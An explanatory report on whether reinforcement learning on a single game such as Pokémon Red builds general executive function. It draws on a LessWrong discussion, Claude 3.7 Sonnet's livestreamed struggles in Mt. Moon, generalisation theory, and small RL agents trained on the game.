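# Why training a model on one game, such as Pokémon, can teach it that game without building general executive function

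## The claim about Pokémon, and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by letting it act, giving it a numerical reward, and adjusting it slightly to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. Games suit RL well because a program can compute the reward from the score or the player's position, without a human judge. A model trained this way on one game usually gets better at that game, but it is less obvious what else it gets better at. Playing well seems to require planning, remembering what one was doing and noticing when one is stuck, so one might expect the model to learn these skills too.

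Two commenters on LessWrong, an online forum where AI is a frequent subject, discussed this claim in March 2025 in response to a post about a livestream of Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing the Game Boy game Pokémon Red. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, the month before. In the post, *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, Bradshaw (2025) judged that it was playing badly.

Carl Feynman wrote that a task at which an AI is "lousy but not hopeless" is an excellent feedback signal for RL. (A model can't learn from a task if it never earns a reward or already succeeds every time.) Another commenter, ChristianKl, replied that Pokémon is an easy signal for getting better at Pokémon, but that an AI trained on it naively would learn to solve the game and would not necessarily acquire executive function, the set of abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal. ChristianKl thought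 computer programming was likely to give better feedback because the learner has to find many different solutions.

Feynman agreed at once. He had been imagining a system that practises on many Pokémon-like tasks in artificial worlds, but had not said so. ChristianKl doubted that enough such games exist, given what each one costs to make. Feynman answered that he meant any game with a series of obstacles in a large, fairly open world, with items to carry and a small set of actions at each point, and that a program could generate unlimited numbers of them. He conceded that earlier attempts at RL on computer-generated games "haven't worked that well". The two therefore disagreed about the supply and promise of generated worlds, but not about training on Pokémon alone.

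### What a player of Pokémon Red has to do

The player walks a character through a connected map of towns, roads and caves, catches creatures called Pokémon, and trains them in turn-based battles. The player must earn a badge from each of eight bosses, the gym leaders, before the final battles. Battles follow fixed rules (water attacks are strong against fire, for instance). If every Pokémon on the team faints, the player blacks out, reappears at the last Pokémon Center (a kind of hospital) they visited, and has to walk back.

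Much of the game's difficulty lies outside the battles. The way forward often depends on something the player did, or failed to do, far away. The player must talk to a character named Bill before the story will continue, find a key card on the floor in an out-of-the-way corner of a large office building called Silph Co., and, late in the game, push boulders onto switches. Pressing buttons at random will not get a player through the game. Bradshaw's post originally claimed that it had, but Bradshaw withdrew the claim after several commenters objected. One of them, gwern, pointed to the many bottlenecks and to the ways a player can permanently ruin a game, such as by throwing away items.

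In RL, training changes the policy, which is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. The policy is now usually a neural network, and a small one can press the game's buttons directly. Claude instead played as a language-model agent. A program sends the model a description of the situation, the model writes some reasoning and chooses an action, the program carries out the action, and the cycle repeats thousands of times. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its observations, tools, memory and prompts and carries out its actions.

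Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) lists the essentials of this harness: a basic memory, the pixels of the screen, and function calls for pressing buttons. According to *The Blackout Strategy*, by justismills, the harness also marked on the screenshot where the character could walk, read values such as location and health directly from the game's memory, offered a command for walking to a given coordinate, and let Claude keep any number of note files. A "critic" module commented when play seemed to be going off course.

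According to the developer, nobody had trained the model for this game. In Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, David Hershey, who built the project at Anthropic, explained that he wanted to see how Claude copes with very long tasks. If he had only wanted Claude to finish the game, he could have programmed a route for it to follow, but that would have tested how well Claude follows instructions, which he already knew. A player can finish Pokémon Red by working out what to do or by following a route they were given, and the final screen looks the same in both cases.

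The livestream therefore showed what a general model could do in a game it had read about but, according to Hershey, had not practised. ChristianKl was instead warning about the next step, rewarding such a model for progress until it plays well.

### Executive function and transfer

The term "executive function" comes from psychology. In *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000) describe executive functions as general-purpose control mechanisms that regulate other mental processes. They gave 137 college students fairly simple tasks chosen to draw on three of these functions: shifting between tasks or approaches, updating the contents of working memory, and inhibiting a dominant response. The three functions were moderately correlated but clearly separable in the statistical analysis.

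Diamond (2013), in *Executive Functions*, identifies much the same three core functions, calls them inhibition, working memory and cognitive flexibility, and treats planning, reasoning and problem solving as built out of them. The number of components is still unsettled. Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2018), in *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, note that later analyses of the same type have supported inconsistent models, some with a single dimension. This report needs only a working list: holding and updating information, suppressing a habitual response, switching approach, and planning.

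Pokémon Red appears to call on all of these, at least the first time through. In a cave with several ladders, the player has to remember which ones led nowhere (updating). When the exit that looks nearest is a dead end, the player has to resist heading for it. After a plan has failed five times, the player should switch to another. Getting the team strong enough for the next boss on the way there also takes some planning.

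"The first time through" is an important qualification. Diamond defines executive functions as those needed when "going on automatic" would be ill-advised, insufficient or impossible. Miyake and colleagues report a general view that executive control is most involved when a task is new, so repeating a test may make it worse at measuring that control. If roughly the same is true of a model in training, the model has to search the cave on its first visit, but by its ten-thousandth it can follow a fixed series of turns, because the walls and ladders haven't moved. The game may then no longer exercise the ability it was meant to train. This analogy from people to networks could be wrong, but it makes ChristianKl's worry reasonable even if Pokémon is a good test of executive function for someone new to it.

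Transfer is improvement on a task that was not part of the training. It ranges from near to far as the new task becomes less similar to the old one, with no sharp line between the two. If a model trains on Pokémon Red and then does better in another role-playing game with its own caves and bosses, that is fairly near transfer. Getting better at keeping a long programming job on course would be far transfer. Narrow competence, by contrast, is skill that works in the training game but disappears when someone changes or replaces the game.

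Control abilities are general-purpose by definition, so if training on Pokémon built executive function, the improvement should transfer to other tasks, including some very unlike Pokémon. If the model improves only at Pokémon Red, it learned something other than executive function.

### What went wrong on the livestream

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well by the standard of earlier models. Anthropic's graph shows it winning three badges, whereas Claude 3.0 Sonnet had failed to leave the house where the game begins. The graph also shows that the run took about 35,000 actions, each with its own written reasoning. Bradshaw estimated this at perhaps 140 hours of play and compared it with an average of 26 hours for a person to complete the whole game. That average is shaky because, as the commenter Davidmanheim objected, it comes from people who finished the game and reported their times to a website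 for enthusiasts.

The trouble was worst in Mt. Moon, a cave of a few levels near the start. Claude took 78 hours to get out on one run and about 68 on the next. It walked in loops, tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten, and searched solid walls for exits. It kept choosing a shorter route that was a trap over the longer one that led out. A commenter called MrCheeze noticed that even after Claude wrote in its notes that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through a wall, it could still try the wall again each time it came into view. The run that had taken 78 hours in Mt. Moon later ended because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to Bill. It kept circling the same buildings and occasionally wrote that the game might be broken.

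Hershey's team then gave Claude a better memory, with short-term and long-term files that it could edit and archive, and its navigation improved. But on the next run, all of its Pokémon fainted in Mt. Moon, and the character reappeared at the Pokémon Center in front of the cave. Claude concluded that it had come out on the far side, recorded the cave as cleared, and deleted its notes on the route.

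The best-known episode of the stream followed, and justismills describes it in detail. Claude had "cleared Mt. Moon" on its list of achievements, so it treated every return to the cave as an accidental step backwards. It couldn't find a direct way out, so it let its Pokémon faint on purpose to reach the Pokémon Center, which, according to its notes, was a short walk from the next city. It wrote a strategy file for doing this and carried out the strategy at least eight times in a row. The critic module, which was meant to catch such errors, at first confirmed that Claude had already cleared the cave. Each blackout looked like a success because Claude did arrive at the Pokémon Center, as planned.

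Claude's deliberate blackouts fit justismills's description, greedy hill-climbing, better than Engadget's, which counts them among Claude's more novel solutions. Each step was sensible given Claude's notes, but the notes were wrong. The blackouts got Claude out of the cave, but always on the side where it had entered. It reached the next city only after the critic identified the loop, according to another commenter.

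Bradshaw also reports a less obvious failure, described by a friend who had watched much of the stream. Claude could train its Pokémon or advance through the map when either was its current goal, but it could not do both at once efficiently. Nor would it decide, when its team was battered, to stop advancing and train for a while, as a person would almost without noticing. The friend concluded that executive function is "an unsolved problem", and ChristianKl took up the term "executive function" too.

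Hershey saw the same stream more favourably. He said Claude 3.7 Sonnet would make a guess and act on it for hours, but earlier models would have done so more or less forever. Both judgements can be true, since Hershey was comparing Claude with its predecessors and Bradshaw was comparing it with a child.

### Marks's objection

In the longest-running dispute under *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, Sam Marks thought the comparison with a child was overconfident. When he was eight or nine, he could not get out of the first room of Pokémon Red, where Claude 3.0 Sonnet also got stuck. To leave, the player has to stand on a carpet and press down, which nothing on the screen makes clear. Other players had similar stories, including one who blacked out at Mt. Moon as a child, thought the game was over, and deleted the save file. Bradshaw answered that people are much better at getting unstuck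 because they try new things and learn from mistakes. Marks was not sure of that either, because children who are stuck ask someone and Claude had nobody to ask. He later conceded that he would have had little to complain about if the post had said "worse than a 9 year old".

Marks also wanted to separate memory, vision and executive function, which the post had bundled together. He guessed that Claude's executive function on its own "actually isn't that bad" and might even be at human level or above. Its memory, especially its visual memory, seemed to him worse than a six-year-old's.

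Psychologists call this problem task impurity. Executive functions act on other cognitive processes, so any test of them also measures those processes. Miyake and colleagues warn that a low score on a single executive test does not necessarily mean poor executive functioning. Pokémon Red is a very impure test when a model with poor vision plays it from pixels, because a model that cannot tell a door from a wall will look like a poor planner.

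Still, vision and memory cannot easily explain every failure. When Claude received better notes, its remaining failures came from not using them well. The deleted notes can be traced to a mistake about where the character was standing, which may have been an error of perception. But the blackouts continued long after that mistake, with the same outcome each time, and a player who checked the plan against its results would have had reason to drop it. The episodes on the stream do not establish how much each weakness contributed, and Marks himself only guessed.

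His distinction also applies to gains. If a laboratory trained a model on Pokémon Red and its progress doubled, the model might have learned to plan, but it might just as well have learned to recognise the game's doors or where the exit of Mt. Moon is. The higher score would not show which. Someone who accepts everything Marks said about the livestream therefore has another reason to share ChristianKl's doubt.

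### What the claim commits one to

ChristianKl's sentence was brief and hedged. Spelled out, it comes to something like this:

> Rewarding a model for progress in one game can make it better at that game without making it better at holding goals in mind, suppressing habits, switching approaches or planning in other tasks.

The word "can" limits the claim to saying that a high score in the training game does not guarantee the general ability. A model that trained on a single game and improved at something quite different would therefore not refute it. An agent that fails as soon as the colours on the screen change is an instance of the claim, but does not show that training on one game always has this result. Nobody in the exchange held that training on Pokémon cannot build executive function.

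The claim is modest, but evidence can show how much it matters. If training on one game nearly always improved control in unrelated tasks, across different games and kinds of model, the claim would still be true but would have little practical importance. If such improvement were rare, anyone who wanted a more capable agent would have reason not to rely on it. The answer may well depend on what the model could already do before training and on how much the game varies between attempts. ChristianKl used the word "naively", and compared Pokémon with programming because programming demands many different solutions. That suggests variety is what matters, and Feynman's generated worlds were an attempt to supply it.

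The claim is also only about whether practice at the game builds general ability, not whether general ability improves play. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, a much later model, finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, and its readers knew of no special training for the game. If there was none, the run is evidence that a model that becomes more capable in general can also become better at Pokémon. ChristianKl asked whether becoming better at Pokémon makes a model more capable in general, and answering that requires looking at models that trained on a game.

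## What a reward from one game asks a model to learn

Whether practice at a game makes a model more capable in general depends partly on what the training rewards. In a game, the reward depends only on the results of play, not on how the network arrived at its choices.

### The objective and the update

Write M for a game, π for a policy, and r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_T for the rewards the agent collects in one episode. Training on that game tries to raise the expected return:

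> J_M(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

The E stands for an average over luck in the game and randomness in the policy's choices. Most algorithms also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, once for every step of delay, so earlier rewards count more.

Someone who wants a model to cope with new situations has a different objective in mind. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, set the two side by side. If games (or levels of one game) come from some distribution D, the second objective is:

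> J_D(π) = the average of J_M(π) over games M drawn from D

Nobody can play every game in D, so training uses a sample of N games and raises the average return on those. When the model trains on Pokémon Red alone, N = 1, and the first formula has no term for any other game.

The simplest way to raise the return is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. After an episode with return G, it changes the network's weights θ as follows:

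> θ ← θ + α · G · Σₜ ∇ ln π_θ(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is what the agent has observed up to then, and α is a small step size. The term ∇ ln π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. When an episode goes well, every action in it becomes a little more likely, including the useless ones, whose effects average out over many episodes.

Suppose a policy with one weight, θ, turns left at a junction with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 it turns left half the time. If it turns left and earns a reward of 1, the gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so with α = 0.1 the weight rises to 0.05 and the probability of turning left rises to 51.2%. If it turns right and earns nothing, G is 0 and the weight stays the same. After enough episodes it turns left nearly every time.

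A network could choose left by looking ahead, by reacting to a torch on the wall, or because left came seventh in a memorised list, and the return would be the same. If a stored route, a set of reactions and a real planner all finish the game with equal return, the objective doesn't favour any of them, so something else must determine which one training produces.

One such factor is which policy training finds first, because once a policy earns nearly the maximum reward, the network has little more to gain from switching to a different one. Network capacity also matters, since a small network cannot store a very long list and one without memory cannot keep its place in a list. Regularisation, which penalises large weights or complicated solutions, favours compact policies. The starting weights matter too, because they may already contain something close to a planner or a walkthrough.

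Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, study a standard problem in control theory. They prove that how well a controller copes with starting positions it wasn't trained on depends on how much of the system's range the training starts lead it to explore. The setting is far simpler than a video game, but it shows that performance in new situations can depend on the experience gained in training as well as the score achieved there.

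### One maze and many mazes

Suppose a maze has 20 junctions, each with two ways on, one of which is a dead end. The right choice at each junction takes one bit to store, so the whole route takes 20 bits. Replaying that route in a new random maze, without turning round, works only if the right choices happen to be the same at all 20 junctions, which has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

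A search rule works in any maze of this type: go left, and if that is a dead end, come back and go right. Suppose this rule takes 2,000 bits to store, because the network has to recognise a dead end, turn round, and remember which way it has tried. The figure is invented, but a different one would only shift the result. For one maze, the stored route takes a hundredth as many bits. The route is also faster, because the search rule leads into about ten dead ends per maze, so it earns a higher return when rewards are discounted.

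Storing N mazes takes about 20N bits, not counting the bits needed to recognise which maze the agent is in. At N = 100 that is 2,000 bits, the same as the search rule, and with more mazes the search rule takes fewer bits than storage. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a similar crossover in supervised learning, where a network trains on examples with known answers. Memorising is more efficient for very small datasets but becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. At some critical size, memorising and generalising are about equally efficient, and well above that size generalising is more efficient.

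Training may not find the rule, even though the rule needs fewer resources than the stored route. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call this obstacle reachability in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Nearly all training methods improve a network by small local steps, so they need a path to the good solution along which performance rises almost all the way. The stored route has such a path if the designer adds a small reward for each junction passed (reward shaping), because each correct turn then earns a reward as soon as the network learns it.

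The search rule is harder to learn in pieces, because most of it has to be in place before any of it helps. An agent that has learned to come back from dead ends, but not to remember which way it has already tried, will keep walking into the same dead end.

### How many levels a guarantee needs

A simple bound from learning theory gives a sense of how much a training score reveals about new levels. Let H be a finite set of policies and let every return lie between 0 and 1. If the N training levels come independently from D, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in H has a true average return no lower than its training average minus

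> √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2N) )

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that the chance of a given policy's training average exceeding its true average by more than ε is at most e^(−2Nε²). With |H| policies, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most |H| times that bound. Setting this larger bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

There are 2^2000 different policies of 2,000 bits, so ln|H| is about 1,386. With δ = 0.05, the numbers for the maze example are these:

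| Training mazes (N) | Bits to store every route | Bits for the search rule | Possible gap between training and true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2,000 | 26 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.08 |

Returns cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 26 on the gap is uninformative. The bound is still uninformative at 100 mazes, where searching has just become the solution that needs fewer bits, and it drops below 1 only at about 700. At 100,000 mazes, it implies with 95% confidence that a 2,000-bit policy that solves all the training mazes will solve at least 92% of new ones.

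Real networks are much bigger than 2,000 bits. By the same calculation, a network with a million 16-bit weights would need about 800 million levels to bring the gap down to 0.08. Networks often generalise far better than this calculation implies, because gradient descent tends towards some solutions and away from others. So when the bound is too loose to be informative, a perfect score on one game doesn't guarantee anything about a second game, but the network may still do well there.

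*PEGASUS* (2013), which chooses policies by testing them on sampled scenarios, gives a more general guarantee of the same type. The guarantee depends on the complexity of the policy class and the number of scenarios, not on how complicated the environment is, so one large, intricate game is no substitute for many games. It also covers only the distribution from which the scenarios were sampled. If a model trains on 100,000 random variations of Pokémon Red, its results are evidence of how well it will play another variation, but not of how well it will do a programming job.

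### What a known game stops rewarding

The bound would be much the same for a network that sorts photographs. Ghosh and colleagues describe a further problem, specific to acting over time. Some behaviour is worthwhile only when the agent is uncertain, and an agent is no longer uncertain about a game it has fully learned.

In their illustration, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so map-reading earns more reward there, and the robot learns to do that instead of peeking. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would have done better to peek.

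After an agent trains on a limited set of levels, what it has seen fits many possible versions of the full game. On a new level, it doesn't know which version it is in, so it lacks information that matters even if the screen shows everything. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting on incomplete information. They prove that, if the agent's prior beliefs are right, a policy's average return in this problem equals its expected return on the test.

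In their experiment, an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name its type, out of ten. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and can guess up to 20 times. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard RL algorithm that learns how much reward to expect from each action. On new pictures, it either guessed right at once or repeated the same wrong answer until it ran out of guesses, losing 20 points. An agent that works by elimination loses at most 9, since there are only nine wrong answers. The two agents had the same score in training because neither made a wrong first guess, so nothing rewarded trying a different answer after a mistake.

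Claude's repeated attempts on the same wall in Mt. Moon look similar. Claude's developer says it had not been trained on Pokémon, so this argument does not explain that failure, but it does give a reason to doubt that training on Mt. Moon would fix the failure. An agent that knows the cave never holds a false belief about where the exit is, so it is never rewarded for testing and dropping one.

Training on one game would also remove hedging. In an example adapted from a proof by Ghosh and colleagues, there are two equally likely games and three actions. The first action earns 1 point in game A and loses 2 in game B. The second does the reverse, and the third earns nothing in either. When the game is unknown, the third action is the best choice, because each of the others loses half a point on average. But in each game, one of the other actions earns more, so training on either game alone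 would remove the third action.

When only one game is possible and the agent can see its full state, a classical result is that some policy that always makes the same choice in the same state does as well as any policy that uses memory. The agent still explores during training because the algorithm makes it act partly at random, but the finished policy no longer needs to explore. Pokémon Red does not quite meet the full-state condition, because the screen does not show whether the player has talked to Bill, so some memory is still useful, but only for the particular facts that matter in this game.

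Ghosh and colleagues show that random behaviour is not a general remedy either. Methods that only keep a policy somewhat random can perform arbitrarily badly, because the right amount of randomness depends on what the agent is unsure of. Their method trains four policies on overlapping subsets of the levels and penalises them for disagreeing. It clearly beat a standard algorithm on unseen levels in three of the four games they tried.

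### A score earned without looking at the screen

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that shows memorised routes can earn scores in real games. The Arcade Learning Environment is a widely used collection of Atari 2600 games for testing agents. In its original form, each game always started in the same state, and the same joystick movements always led to the same result.

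The Brute is a program that keeps a tree of every sequence of actions and screen observations it has been through. It replays the best sequence found so far and occasionally tries a random action in case that leads to a better one. In a deterministic game, the actions determine what will appear on the screen, so the program is in effect storing a list of joystick movements.

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN, giving each 50 million frames of play per game. The Brute scored 6,909 in Asterix against DQN's 3,501, and 1,432 in Space Invaders against 673. It lost in the other three games, including Freeway, where it scored 1.1 against 32.2. In an earlier comparison under different rules, it had outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

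They then introduced "sticky actions", where at each step the game had a 0.25 probability of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. The Brute's score fell to 308 in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's scores hardly changed, at 3,123 and 687. Varying only the start of the game would have exposed the Brute less clearly, because everything after the start would still have been deterministic.

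The Brute shows that one could not tell from the score whether a program had memorised a route or was responding to the screen. Its designers wrote it to exploit determinism, so it does not show that neural networks memorise routes without being designed to. Machado and colleagues also reproduce a result by Hausknecht and Stone in which networks did something similar. The memorising version did better in the deterministic games but much worse once there was mild randomness, whereas a version trained with randomness still did well.

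Sticky actions can distinguish a memorized sequence of moves from a policy that responds to the screen, but they can't show whether that policy plans or only reacts. DQN passed this test, and it could have done so without planning.

### Whether a long, partly random game forces planning

Pokémon Red is much longer than an Atari game, and its wild encounters and battles depend partly on chance. This may mean that no network could memorise the game and only a policy that plans would do well.

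Hubinger and colleagues give the theoretical basis for this objection. If a maze is long enough, a list of every turn takes more space than a general method for solving mazes. A training process that favours short descriptions might therefore produce a model that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one. In the example above, this would happen at 2,000 junctions.

But a shorter description gives the search rule an advantage only if space is scarce. A Game Boy has eight buttons, so one press takes three bits. A list of 35,000 presses, the number of actions in Claude's three-badge run, takes about 105,000 bits, or 13 kilobytes. That is far more than the search rule needs, but a network with a million 16-bit weights holds 16 million bits. A planner for Pokémon would also take up space, since it would have to contain what each attack does and what the story requires. It is unclear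 how strongly training favours short descriptions in practice, and Hubinger and colleagues present the maze as a simple illustration.

Randomness is a better defence against memorised routes, but a model can cope with it by learning reactions. The rule "use a water attack against a fire Pokémon" works however the random events turn out. Even a fixed route can sometimes survive randomness. GamesRadar's *It only takes 2 years to become a god* describes how a player called MartSnack finished Pokémon Platinum, a later game in the series, with a single list of button presses that works for all 4,294,967,296 of the game's random seeds. A seed is the number that determines in advance how a playthrough's "random" events will turn out.

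The list is built for the worst case. A wild Pokémon usually appears within 6 to 17 steps in tall grass, but on some seeds it takes 195, so the list always includes enough presses for 195 steps. Other tricks delay the faster playthroughs. For example, when a Chimchar reaches level nine and can learn a new move, the presses keep that playthrough looping through the menu until the slower ones catch up.

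So a player can finish a long Pokémon game, random events included, without looking at the screen. This is little evidence of what RL would find, since MartSnack needed nearly two years and more than 50 billion simulations, and RL has no obvious reason to arrive at such a list. Making the list also took a great deal of planning, but a person did that beforehand, and the list contains only the results. A policy trained for millions of episodes could likewise contain only the results of a search that finished during training.

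The objection is partly right. A single game of chess or Go can branch into so many positions that memorized routes and simple reactions are not enough, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that the best programs for these games search explicitly during play. The number of situations that need different answers therefore matters more than the number of games. Pokémon Red seems mixed in this respect, because the map is identical every time but battles vary with the teams and with luck. Training would probably encourage flexible play in battles more than a general way of exploring caves, although this is an inference from the theory and not a measured result.

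### When training favours planning

Hubinger and colleagues put the case for variety into a small model. Training has a total budget P, roughly the number of training steps. It can spend the budget on tuning a policy's responses directly, or on building a policy that searches for good actions during play. Let x be the amount of search such a policy does, f(x) the cost of building it, and N the number of situations, each needing a completely different response. Direct tuning has to be shared among all N situations, but search goes entirely into whichever situation the agent is in. The best x is the one that maximises

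> (P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With one situation, the best x is 0.5, which adds almost nothing to a total of about 10,000. A policy with x = 50 would lower the total to 7,550. With 100 situations, that same policy becomes the best choice, yielding 125 per situation, compared with 100 without any search.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and it doesn't cover whether training can reach the searching policy. They expect memory to make learned search more likely, because the network can carry partial results from one step to the next, but they expect a penalty on computing time to make it less likely, because answers prepared in advance are quicker.

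A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It shows that any agent that performs well enough across a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy. An agent that has pursued only one goal in one game does not meet the theorem's condition of diverse goals. Even when an agent meets it, the theorem guarantees only a model of that agent's own environment.

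Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, study when this type of training produces thinking. Model-free algorithms, such as REINFORCE and DQN, do not use a model of how the game responds to actions. Hanna and Corrado define a thought as any action that earns no reward and changes nothing in the world, but changes the agent's internal state and so may change what it does next.

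Their first result is that an optimal policy never thinks. Suppose a policy thinks for k steps before acting. This delays all later rewards by k steps, so discounting multiplies their value by γ^k. A policy that took the same action immediately would collect the full value, so the first policy is not optimal. With γ = 0.9, each step of thinking reduces the value of later rewards by a tenth.

Thinking can still be useful before the policy is optimal. Hanna and Corrado prove that an improvement step switches from acting to thinking only if the thought leads to an internal state from which the current policy already earns more, so the better behaviour must already be in the network. They demonstrate this with an agent that has two internal states and moves along a corridor of ten positions. It walks away from the goal in the first state and towards it in the second. After one round of improvement,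 it has learned to switch states by thinking and then walk to the goal. After four rounds, it no longer switches when the goal is near. After ten, it walks straight to the goal from any position without thinking.

This is close to what ChristianKl feared about naive training on one game. But the proof assumes that the policy can store the best action for every situation, which a small network could not do in a large game. Hanna and Corrado mention limited capacity as a possible reason why thinking would remain valuable, but leave the question open.

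They also tried a slightly richer task on a grid of 25 squares. They first trained a network to go to the lower right corner after the signal A and to the upper left after B. They then used REINFORCE to teach it a new task, visiting the lower right and then the upper left, with a reward only at the end. An agent that could give itself the signals learned fastest. It settled on giving itself A, walking to the lower right, giving itself B and walking to the upper left. An agent with the same earlier training but without the signals learned much more slowly. Agents that started from scratch never learned the task, whether or not they had the signals.

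In this small world, reward on one task taught an agent to direct abilities it already had, but it did not produce those abilities in an agent that started with none. Language models start with many abilities, and Hanna and Corrado found that all eleven they tested were much better at adding five four-digit numbers when the prompt contained the running totals. The researchers supplied those totals, so the test did not measure whether the models would have worked them out unprompted.

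## How a small network learns to play through Pokémon Red

The networks that people have trained from scratch on Pokémon Red start with random weights and no abilities. They have only a few million parameters (adjustable weights), thousands of times fewer than a large language model. One of them has still finished the game, with a lot of help.

### How far the agents have got

Peter Whidden popularized this kind of training with a 2023 video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning*. The video follows his agents through a forest and the first gym to Mt. Moon, the cave where Claude later got stuck. Sportskeeda's *AI can now learn to play Pokemon Red* puts the training at about five years of simulated game time, which Whidden could collect quickly by running many copies of the game. He published the code in *PokemonRedExperiments* under the name PWhiddy and added a simpler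 training script in October 2024.

Whidden then joined a more formal study, *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which trained networks of 2 million parameters, or 4 million with a memory component, to play about the first 20% of the game. The standard agent beat Brock, the first gym leader, in 99% of test episodes and reached Cerulean City, beyond Mt. Moon, in 85%. It beat Misty, the second gym leader, in only 27%, and it never completed all the tasks the researchers set in that city. The study does not report completing Pokémon Red, although *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) credits it with doing so.

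David Rubinstein and collaborators, some of whom had worked on the same study, developed the agent that did finish the game. They announced it in *Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters* (2025). Rubinstein's write-up puts the network at about 5 million parameters, or 20 megabytes (*RL Algorithm and Policy*), and the training time at between seven hours and a week (*The Environment*). The developers themselves reported that the agent finished the game, and their software played parts of it for the agent.

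Such agents are still hard to train. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) reports that they often repeat actions in a loop, open menus over and over, or wander about. The paper's own system only has to leave the house, reach the tall grass, and win the first battle against the player's rival.

### One agent, step by step

Pleines and colleagues' agent starts a little way into the game, after an errand that involves walking back and forth. It already has Squirtle, a water Pokémon with an advantage over Brock's rock Pokémon.

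At each step, the network receives the current screen and two earlier ones, in greyscale at half resolution. It also receives a small map of nearby positions it has already visited, the health and level of each Pokémon on its team, and a list of completed story events. It doesn't receive the species of its Pokémon or the attacks they know.

The network then chooses one of seven buttons. The software holds the button for 8 frames and leaves it released for 16, so each decision takes about 0.4 seconds of game time. Training uses PPO, which is a policy-gradient method like REINFORCE but limits how far one update can change the probability of an action.

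There are four rewards:

| What earns the reward | Amount | How much of it equals one event |
|---|---|---|
| A story event, including important trainer battles | 2 | 1 event |
| A map position not yet visited in this episode | 0.005 | 400 positions |
| Restored health | 2.5 for one Pokémon's full health | 80% of one Pokémon's health |
| Higher levels | 0.5 per level until the team's levels add up to 22, then 0.125 | 4 levels, or 16 after the threshold |

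An episode starts with a budget of 10,240 steps, a little over an hour of game time, and each completed event adds 2,048. Because the budget changes, some of the 32 copies of the game can be at the start while others are further on. If episodes had a fixed length, all the copies would restart together, and the network would keep training on the same stretch and risk forgetting the others.

The discount factor is 0.997, so rewards more than a few hundred steps away hardly count. Pleines and colleagues put the effective horizon at about 333 steps, or a little over two minutes of play. As a result, when they let an agent choose its first Pokémon, it always took Charmander, a poor choice against Brock, because Charmander's ball was one button press closer than Squirtle's and two closer than Bulbasaur's.

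Waiting one more step for a reward of 2 reduces its value by 0.3%, or 0.006. Beating Brock also earns 2, but at least 3,000 steps later, when discounting has reduced its value to about 0.00024. Saving one button press is therefore worth about 25 times as much as beating Brock. The agent has almost no incentive to plan for him, though a child who knew that a rock trainer was coming might well do so.

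### From Pewter City to Cerulean City

An agent with a two-minute horizon can cross Mt. Moon, a journey of many thousands of steps, because it earns rewards along nearly the whole route. Suppose it leaves Brock's gym in Pewter City, wins six trainer battles that count as events, visits 600 new positions, gains eight levels while the team's levels total less than 22, and twice restores one Pokémon from no health to full. These counts are invented, but the reward rates are those in the table. The agent earns 12 for the battles, 3 for the new positions, 4 for the levels and 5 for healing, for a total of 24. The battles also extend its episode by 12,288 steps.

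None of those points is for crossing the cave. But the agent earns nothing more for revisiting ground or for trainers it has already beaten, so most of the remaining reward lies ahead. Pursuing that reward can take it to Cerulean City without the city ever being its goal. The standard agent took about 25,300 steps to get there, compared with 11,200 for skilled human players, and blacked out about nine times per episode, compared with twice for the humans.

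Fewer rewards guide the agent at Bill's house, north of Cerulean City. The player has to do three simple things there in order, and leaving before the third undoes the first two. In one version with faster text and no battle animations, 71% of agents visited the house, but only 19% of all agents completed the quest. Agents with the memory component completed it much more often, with 49% reaching Cerulean City and 48% finishing the quest.

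This is weak evidence that training can teach a network to keep track of what it is doing, at least within one house. The result varied widely across only five training runs, and the agents with memory were worse at beating Brock (76% against 99%).

After Bill's house, the rewards no longer guide the agent. A small tree blocks the third gym, and the player has to find an item that teaches the move Cut, teach it to a suitable Pokémon through the menus, and use Cut while facing the tree. Nothing earlier in the game requires any of these steps, and none of the agents completed the sequence. Pleines and colleagues concluded that the agents would need another reward to learn it.

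### A reward that backfired

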